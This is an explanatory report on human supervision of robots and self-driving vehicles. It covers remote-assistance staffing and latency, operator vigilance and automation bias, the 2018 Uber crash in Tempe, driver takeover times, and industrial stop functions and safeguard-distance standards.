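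So the queue doesn't grow forever, but almost a third of the cars are held up at any moment, possibly in the middle of junctions. A real jam could be worse, because cars stuck behind a stopped one may also send requests for help. It could be milder if many cars resolve the problem without help while they wait, as Waymo says its cars usually do.

Suppose that on an ordinary day each car sends only one request an hour. The fleet then sends about 17 requests a minute, which 12 agents could answer while busy 70% of the time. Unrelated requests tend to even out in a large fleet, so a minute with twice the usual number would be rare. In a city-wide power failure, however, many cars would send requests at once for the same reason. At 200 requests a minute, the company would need 100 agents busy all the time, or 143 busy 70% of the time.

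A company therefore has to staff for the worst shared peak rather than the average, or find a way to make the peak smaller. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day, and projects trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough staff. Such records probably help less with a rare event like the San Francisco blackout.

Keeping 143 people on duty for an event that may happen once a year would be expensive, so a company might prefer to keep extra staff on call or take cars off the road. In the example, 70 agents who are busy 70% of the time can answer 98 requests a minute, which is enough for 490 cars. The company would have to park the other 510, and do it early, because a car waiting for permission to cross a junction can't easily drive itself to a parking space.

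### One person and a hundred robots

The largest field test of one person supervising many robots took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the test, which used a swarm of small drones and wheeled robots built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robots had to search the town for printed tags representing things like hostile people, explosives and intelligence, and respond to what they found. Over the whole exercise, the team used up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

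A "swarm commander" directed the robots from a room with no view of them, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander mostly started parts of a plan the team had written beforehand, or ordered a tactic such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander picks a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football.

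An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor readings of heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. It classed 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the mobile network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to about 30 simulated vehicles that weren't responding properly. This was therefore harder on the commander than controlling a larger swarm that worked.

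One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the robots. In one case, real and simulated drones were mixed, and the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake might endanger the crew near the real ones. The ability to direct a hundred robots didn't carry over to this task, which was much closer to supervising robots individually.

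Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. That seems fair for the task they tested, but there are several reasons for not applying the number elsewhere:

- There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017.
- On the main days of measurement, there were between 81 and 93 physical robots, so the total passed 100 only with simulated ones.
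- In the shift with the most robots, the two commanders shared the work.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the algorithm used an average value for visual workload, which Adams and colleagues expect to be one of the main burdens. An average would hide the worst moments.
- Other people watched for safety, changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and told the commander which tactics to order.

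The swarm therefore needed a good deal more than one person. The result also depends on giving orders to groups of robots. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found in three experiments that group commands are necessary for supervising robots on a large scale, but that operators who use them see less of each robot and have less power to direct it. This matters for meaningful human control because, if one drone out of a hundred is about to hit a bystander, a person commanding the group may not notice it or may not be able to single it out in time.

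### Ratios in rules and in company practice

American rules for small civil drones allow far fewer drones per person than the Fort Campbell test did. According to *GURU* (2026), which describes software for automating engineering and operations work, including work with drone teams, one person may not fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* describes this as a regulatory limit rather than a technical one, but one that reflects how much attention direct control takes. Fan-out is about 1 anyway when a pilot flies a drone by hand. The rule is more limiting when drones mostly fly themselves, and a higher ratio then requires a waiver.

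Companies that run self-driving cars and trucks decide for themselves how many vehicles each remote worker may handle. No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey asked seven of these companies for their policies on the ratio of vehicles to workers, and none stated a required ratio in its reply. Waymo called its ratios confidential, but the fleet and staff numbers it published the same day work out to one agent for about 43 cars.

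A legal limit on the number of cars per remote worker would be easy to check but crude, because it wouldn't reflect how often the cars ask for help. A better rule might set a maximum time a car may wait for an answer and require the company to meet it in a simulated city-wide failure. Zoox's practice of offering fewer robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy is closer to this than any fixed ratio.

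Ratios can also mislead because keeping one worker on duty takes more than one on the payroll. At May Mobility, a remote assistant gets 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift. At five such shifts a week, a company would need about five employees to keep one position staffed day and night, before allowing for illness and holidays.

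### How far a car travels during the delay

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance to the operator, or between an order and its arrival. Markey also asked the companies about this. Their average figures for one direction ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so each delay corresponds to a distance:

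| One-way delay | Company figure | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | May Mobility, lower end of its usual range | 1.4 m |
| 150 ms | Waymo, staff in the United States | 2.1 m |
| 200 ms | Nuro | 2.8 m |
| 250 ms | Waymo, staff abroad | 3.5 m |
| 300 ms | Motional, from car to person | 4.2 m |
| 333 ms | Zoox, worst case | 4.6 m |
| 500 ms | May Mobility, worst case | 6.9 m |

These distances count the delay in only one direction. A remote driver who sees a child step into the road has to wait for the picture, react to it, and then wait for the order to reach the brakes. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way and an assumed reaction time of one second, the car travels 18 metres before it starts to slow. With 500 milliseconds each way, it travels 28 metres. With a driver in the car who reacts equally fast, it would travel 14 metres.

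No company told Markey that it lets staff drive remotely at that speed. The arithmetic makes Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour easier to understand, since a car at that limit would cover less than 6 metres in the 1.3 seconds of the first example. Tesla's software also checks connection quality before it accepts direct control.

Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether it matters that half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo says that distance is much less important than the route through the network, and that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that latency from overseas is two-thirds higher, a difference of 100 milliseconds. A signal takes roughly 55 milliseconds to travel through 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so distance probably explains about half of that difference, and the rest must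 come from the network.

### Why delay harms steering more than advice

A person who steers a robot remotely constantly corrects its last movement. When the video is late, the operator sees no response to a turn of the wheel, turns it further, and then overcorrects in the other direction. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

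Advice usually stays true for longer. If an agent tells a car that a lane is closed, the lane will almost certainly still be closed a third of a second later. In its letter to Markey, Waymo calls remote driving "far more sensitive to latency" for this reason. It says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent spends looking at the scene. A difference of 100 milliseconds between two offices is minor by comparison. Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they receive help, which further reduces the effect of the delay.

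Some advice goes out of date quickly, such as whether a gap in traffic is clear. For such questions, the few seconds the agent takes to answer are a bigger problem than the network delay. The car has to check the answer against its own sensors before acting on it. Waymo describes a car that delayed following an agent's suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

Olsen and Goodrich treat a delayed connection as similar to neglect, because in both cases the robot has to manage without a person for a while. A half-second delay barely affects a robot with a neglect time of 20 minutes, and one person can look after several of them. A robot that needs a correction every half second can't tolerate that delay and takes up one person's whole attention. A faster connection makes such a robot safer to steer, but its operator still can't supervise a second one.

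## Whether a human supervisor notices and acts in time

Someone who supervises a single robot over a perfect connection can still fail to prevent an accident, because they have to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm happens.

Suppose a supervisor is watching a robot forklift when its load begins to tilt. They take three seconds to notice the tilt, two to rule out a crooked camera, one to choose between stopping the forklift and lowering the load, and one to press the button. If the load falls after six seconds, the supervisor is a second too late despite making no mistake. A supervisor can also get a step wrong. One who gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, gets all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

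A supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and these steps tend to fail for different reasons. People stop noticing things when little happens for a long time, and someone who hasn't been following a process struggles to understand what has gone wrong with it. Trust in a machine's output can lead to a bad decision. A person who rarely takes over may also act slowly or clumsily.

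### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Psychologists knew about most of these problems long before robotaxis existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, which covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks the designers can't automate. These usually include taking over when the automatic system fails.

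Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert operator who has only been watching a process may control it like a beginner when they have to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

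They also lack up-to-date knowledge. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over immediately from an automatic system has no time for that. The system may also have masked the fault by compensating for it. For example, a delivery robot that steers against a sticking wheel would seem to drive normally until the wheel jammed.

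Bainbridge points out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account. The operator then can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

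Her remedies depend on the process. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slower failures, operators need regular practice, either running the process by hand for part of each shift or using a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

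Remote agents who answer queries from robotaxis all day probably become good at it, but that practice does little to prepare them to notice a car that is in trouble and hasn't sent a query.

### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge also wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She cited Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies of watch-keeping, which began in the 1940s. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each half hour after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research that followed.

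Most of the decline came early, and people still caught about three-quarters of the jumps at the end. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say researchers still disagree about its cause.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that people may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they now want more evidence before they respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that wanting more evidence explains much of the decline. If that view is right, rest breaks alone may not be enough, and employers would also have to make sure that supervisors are not punished for stopping a robot that turns out to be fine.

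### When only one alarm in 112 is real

Bainbridge's remedy for poor attention is an automatic alarm, but if faults are rare, nearly all alarms will be false. Suppose a robot's software runs 10,000 checks and there is a real fault in one of them. The alarm detects 90% of real faults and goes off by mistake in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. On average, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
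|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| No fault | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| Total | 100.89 | 9,899.11 | 10,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is 0.9 ÷ 100.89, or about one in 112. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm without looking would miss every fault, yet would be right about 111 times out of 112.

Better detection would hardly help, since even if the alarm caught every fault, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to one in 12. Engineers could instead keep the 1% rate and run a second, independent check with the same error rates on everything that set off the first. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would then be real, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of faults. In practice they would probably do worse than this, because two checks that use the same camera can make the same mistake.

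The calculation makes it look fairly reasonable for people to become more reluctant to respond to alarms during a long watch. Someone who has investigated a hundred false alarms has good reason to think the next one is probably false too. Engineers who worry about false alarms may also make their software slower to react, as Uber's engineers did.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence. A supervisor with this bias may act on the machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine hasn't reported it.

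The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Designers can change how much effort a correction takes. If approving a robot's plan takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, the supervisor will probably approve more bad plans.

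Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice vary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded automation bias at rates of 3.9% among people at the US Military Academy at West Point and 9.0% among members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that people simply do what a computer tells them. But the experiment measured automation bias only as following wrong advice, and didn't test whether people overlook a problem that the machine hasn't reported, which is probably the more common danger for robot supervisors.

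A good measure also has to separate the machine's influence from ordinary human error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, counts cases in which someone changed a correct first judgement after seeing the machine's wrong output.

Automation bias seems weaker among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other studies used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry. A professional robot supervisor should do better than those participants, but the advantage may disappear once the job becomes as repetitive as theirs.

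### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

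| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, 243 feet away | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software reclasses her as a bicycle that isn't moving | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency but holds back its braking | Looking down |
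| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

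When the Uber car finally registered an emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car didn't alert her until the pause ended, too late for anyone to act on the alert.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself. But she had put the phone in place before the drive began, so the crash isn't a clear example of attention fading during monitoring.

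The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and she later faced prosecution. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Uber had removed several protections:

- About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second person in each car.
- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
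- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software no longer held back emergency braking, and Volvo's system stayed on.

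Since then, some companies have removed the person at the wheel. In 2019 the NTSB wrote that every production vehicle on public roads still needed a person to monitor it. Waymo's robotaxis now operate without one, since the company's remote agents only answer requests. This removes the monitoring task that the Tempe operator failed at, but the software now has to detect both hazards and its own need for help. Companies still use test drivers, who have to watch the road.

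### How long drivers take to resume control

In many partly automated cars, the driver is still the backup, so researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control after the car asks them to. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles. The largest pooled analysis of these times that it cites covers 520 results from earlier experiments. The average was 2.72 seconds, and results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in the average time and 550 metres in the longest.

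Individual drivers can take even longer than that range suggests. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses data from the same analysis, explains that each result is a group mean, so some drivers were slower than the mean for their group. The times also have a long tail of slow responses. A car designed for the average driver would therefore give many people too little time.

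*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when they had already taken over at least once in the experiment. They also responded faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones.

Researchers' suggestions for how much warning a car should give its driver range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes so early that drivers take it for a false alarm. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations beyond their abilities. Both asked the driver to take over only about half a second before the car left its lane.

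A driver can touch the controls without regaining control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Evidence from real roads suggests that the danger can continue after the handover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and controlled speed under supervision. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time left before a collision, at the current closing speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the system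 switched off.

This doesn't show that taking over made things worse. Drivers often step in because a gap is shrinking, and nobody knows what the systems would have done if the drivers had left them on. But measurements that stop when the driver touches the pedal will miss part of the danger.

### Feeling in control of a failing car

The experiments on takeover requests depend on the car detecting a problem. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. At Delft University of Technology, 24 drivers in a simulator repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. In every automated trial, the car failed without warning and would have hit a motorcyclist if the driver hadn't intervened.

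Each driver shared the steering with the automation in two ways, for four trials each. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously, so the driver could feel and correct the automation's steering. In traded control, only one of them steered at a time. The automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and gradually took over again about a second after the driver relaxed.

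Drivers reacted to the failures faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. The researchers detected the first reaction differently in each mode, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's argument that people actively controlling a process are better able to handle its failures.

After each trial, the drivers rated how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car. The questions came from the four practical properties that researchers at Delft had derived from tracking and tracing. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected.

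Shared control had both the higher ratings for control and the faster reactions, which doesn't fit one possible explanation, that people who feel in control may become complacent and pay less attention. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger turn of the wheel, which may make drivers more aware of having acted.

The data confirmed only one of the 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was following a recorded path and had no understanding of the driver, so a manufacturer could make drivers feel understood just by making the steering gentler.

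George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the university's student and research community. They knew the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in every automated trial, so they must have been more alert than a commuter whose car has worked perfectly for a year. Even so, the experiment gives investigators a reason not to rely on supervisors' own accounts of how much control they had.

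### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies give the public a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm these cause.

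Green was writing about government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, but the argument applies well to Tempe. Uber had a trained operator in the seat, a ban on phones and a camera pointing at her. The car nominally had a human backup, which helped make it seem acceptable to switch off Volvo's braking and hold back Uber's own.

The obvious reply is that bad oversight is a reason to improve oversight. There is evidence that better design and training help:

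- In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, a simulator study, between 17.9% and 25.6% of drivers took control before they had looked back at the road. When the car first asked them to monitor the road, fewer than 2.6% did.
- *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* found that drivers took over faster when the two warnings were five or seven seconds apart than when they were three or nine seconds apart. The spacing made no significant difference for drivers who scored high on neuroticism.
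- The meta-analysis of 129 studies links earlier takeover experience to faster responses, which supports training.

These results are mostly about drivers who receive a warning, so they support the reply for the later steps, understanding and acting. They provide little evidence about whether people notice a rare fault without a warning. The faster reactions under shared steering are better evidence on that point, but shared steering works by keeping the person busy with one machine, so a company that wants one employee to look after dozens of robots can't use it.

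Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then review the case. A robot company could do something similar by measuring how often its supervisors catch faults under working conditions.

Such a test is hard to run realistically. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, the company would need about 300,000 checks to see how its supervisors handle 30 faults. Staging faults more often would be quicker, but supervisors who expect a fault every few minutes will be more alert than they would be at work. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. The company could stage the faults in a simulator instead, but it should assume that its supervisors will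 catch fewer of them on an ordinary shift.

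## Stopping a robot, and what it does when contact is lost

A supervisor who notices a fault in time still has to stop the robot, and some ways of stopping it can do more harm than the fault. If the connection has failed, nobody can stop the robot from a distance, and it does whatever its designers chose for that case.

### Four ways to stop a robot

From weakest to strongest, the main ways are:

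- With a software request, someone taps "pause" on a tablet, and the robot's ordinary program ends the movement.
- A protective stop comes from a safety device, such as a laser scanner that detects a person walking towards the robot.
- An emergency stop comes from a person, usually through a red button, and overrides everything else the robot is doing.
- Removing the power, for example by opening the main switch, leaves the motors with no energy.

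The International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots treats normal, protective and emergency stops as separate functions (ISO, 2025). Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Both must also halt other dangerous machinery around the robot, because someone whose sleeve is caught in a conveyor is still in danger after the robot's arm stops.

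The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, that the stop work in every operating mode, and that it stay in force until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine. People shouldn't have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so designers must make sure that stopping creates no new danger. This is fairly easy for a packing machine but very hard for a drone over a crowd. The standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

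### When cutting the power is the wrong choice

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. IEC (2026) lists its 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the categories for robot arms. The last column gives a typical use.

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The controller may have failed |
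| 1 | The robot brakes under control, then the motors lose power | The controller works, but someone is in danger |
| 2 | The robot brakes under control and the power stays on | Someone steps close during normal work |

Schneider Electric calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop because the motors can't help slow the machine. Pressing an emergency stop button doesn't necessarily cause a category 0 stop. According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, emergency and protective stops can each be category 0 or category 1.

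A category 2 stop saves time when people often come near a robot. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, describes a robot that stands still with its power on while sensors check whether anyone is in the area. The robot may restart by itself once everyone has left. If it moves before then, another stop follows immediately.

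Cutting the power immediately is a poor choice for any machine that uses power to stay safe. A magnetic gripper may drop a steel plate, which is why ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep running during an emergency stop. A walking robot falls over. A drone hovering at 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 km/h. A car may come to rest safely, but it then blocks the lane and can't move.

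For these machines, a controlled stop is usually better if the controller still works, but it keeps the motors powered for longer. If a faulty controller is pressing an arm against someone's chest, a category 0 stop is probably the right choice, even if the arm drops what it is holding.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Humanoid robots have no finished industrial safety standard of their own. According to the proposal text published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers robots such as household ones, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

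ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which the committee reviews the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group, so the standard may arrive around the middle of 2028. Novanta says the need for continuous balance control makes these robots' safety systems hard to design. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

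ISO limits even the finished standard to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A household humanoid that somebody steers through a headset would therefore be outside its scope for both reasons. A second part, on fitting balancing robots into a workplace, is to follow.

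### How far away a safeguard has to be

A protective stop helps only if the robot stops before the person reaches it. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a safeguard and the danger. The 2010 edition used S = K × T + C, where C was the distance that part of a body could get past the sensor before the sensor reacted. The current edition, from 2024, replaces C with two terms. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as:

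S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger zone.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm or hand.
- T is the time from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. Anyone who measures it has to use the longest of ten results.
- D_DS is the reaching distance, or how far part of a body can get through or past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts.
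- Z is a supplement for things like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association, works through an example with a factory robot and a camera system above it. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The cameras reliably detect objects of 70 millimetres or more, which isn't fine enough to detect an arm, so the calculation assumes that someone can reach in by a full arm's length of 850 millimetres. The supplement is 50 millimetres for uncertainty about the person's position, plus 70 because an object may have to be inside the zone before the cameras detect it:

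S = (1,600 × 0.3) + 850 + (50 + 70) = 1,450 mm

The monitored zone must therefore extend 1.45 metres beyond the robot's farthest reach. The stopping time accounts for only 480 millimetres of that. With cameras that detect 55-millimetre objects, the reaching distance falls to a forearm's length and S falls to 973 millimetres, which saves almost as much space as making the robot stop instantly would.

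The stopping time still matters because it can change after installation. If worn brakes lengthen it to 0.5 seconds, S rises to 1,770 millimetres, and a zone laid out for 1,450 millimetres is 320 millimetres too small. The formula also shows why ISO doesn't accept an emergency stop button as a substitute for safeguards. If a colleague had to notice the danger and press a button, each second they took would add 1.6 metres to the required distance.

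A mobile robot can also move towards the person, so the standard adds the distance the robot covers while stopping. Suppose a cart travels at 1 metre a second, its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and it then brakes to a halt in 0.5 seconds. It covers 10 centimetres before braking and 25 while braking. A person walking towards it covers 96 centimetres in the same 0.6 seconds, so the two need 1.31 metres between them, plus the reaching distance and the supplement.

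The ISO (2024) standard doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall, or anyone under 14. These limits suit a factory, but the owner of a robot that works among children on a pavement has to work out safe distances some other way.

### Machines that stop when a person lets go

A robot with a hold-to-run switch moves only while someone keeps the switch pressed. OSHA gives the example of a worker guiding a robot as it lifts a heavy box onto a truck. The robot does all the lifting but moves only while the worker presses the switch and directs it.

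People who teach a robot its movements from close by use a related switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. OSHA also limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres a second for this work, so a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop would travel at most 7.5 centimetres.

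A watchdog timer does a similar job over a network. The operator's console sends the robot a short signal at regular intervals, and each signal restarts a countdown on the robot. If the countdown reaches zero, the robot stops. EVS (2025), the Estonian edition of IEC 60204-1, has clauses on hold-to-run switches and on monitoring whether a wireless controller can still control its machine.

A longer countdown causes fewer needless stops but lets the robot travel further before it reacts. Suppose the console sends ten signals a second and 1% of them go missing at random. A robot that stops after two missing signals in a row would stop needlessly about 85 times a day. One that stops after five would stop needlessly about once in 30 years, but at 1.5 metres a second it would travel 75 centimetres before it began to stop. Real signals tend to disappear in bursts, for example when the robot enters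 a lift, so needless stops would be more common than this.

Engineers design a robot with a hold-to-run switch to operate only while a person holds the switch, so the claim that robots need human participation to act is true of that robot. The Perseverance rover and the submarine Ran, by contrast, were designed to operate without a person present.

The devices also can't detect whether the operator is paying attention. A watchdog that monitors a console may only confirm that the console is switched on, even when the operator has left. A hold-to-run switch is meant to detect a hand, but an operator whose hand is tired can tape the switch down.

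### What to do when contact is lost

Designers have several alternatives to making a robot stop at once. The table compares them for a robotaxi, a small drone and a hospital delivery robot.

| Behaviour | On a road | In the air | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until someone resets it | Simple, but may leave the car in traffic | Means landing on whatever is below | Simple, but may block a bed or a fire door |
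| Hold, then resume | Suits a short gap at a kerb or red light | Suits a short gap, but hovering drains the battery | Suits a short gap, such as a lift ride |
| Return to base | May mean a long drive without help | Good with enough charge and a clear route | Good if doors and lifts work without the network |
| Park nearby | Usually the best choice | Good if people marked landing spots beforehand | Good if the corridors have parking bays |
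| Finish the task | Gets the passenger home, but without help if trouble comes | Suits a survey of empty land | Suits urgent medicine that has nearly arrived |

Most gaps in contact are probably short, so a sensible design often combines several of these responses. The drone that inspects the bridge could hover for 20 seconds in case the signal returns, then fly to its marked landing spot. Many drones are set to climb before they fly home, to clear trees and buildings, but a drone underneath a bridge would hit it. This one should first fly out sideways, at a height that keeps it clear of people on the footpath.

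Designers also have to consider what happens when every robot loses contact at once. One hospital robot can return to its dock without trouble, but 20 returning together may block the corridor.

Finishing the task has the most serious drawback, because nobody can cancel it. That may be acceptable for a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre. An army has a reason to choose it for a drone, since an enemy could otherwise send the drone home by jamming its radio. But then the people who launched the drone can't call it off if a school bus arrives near the target. Letting a robot finish a task alone is harder to justify when the task could do more harm.

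### Why a standstill may not be safe enough

The minimal risk condition is the safest stable state a robot can reach by itself when it can't continue. For a car, that usually means parking off the road. For a drone, it means landing, because a hovering drone eventually runs out of power. For a humanoid, it may mean sitting down.

What counts as "minimal" depends on what the robot can still do. A car whose steering has failed in a tunnel may have no better option than to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. A car that has lost only its data connection can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, so the same stop is much harder to justify.

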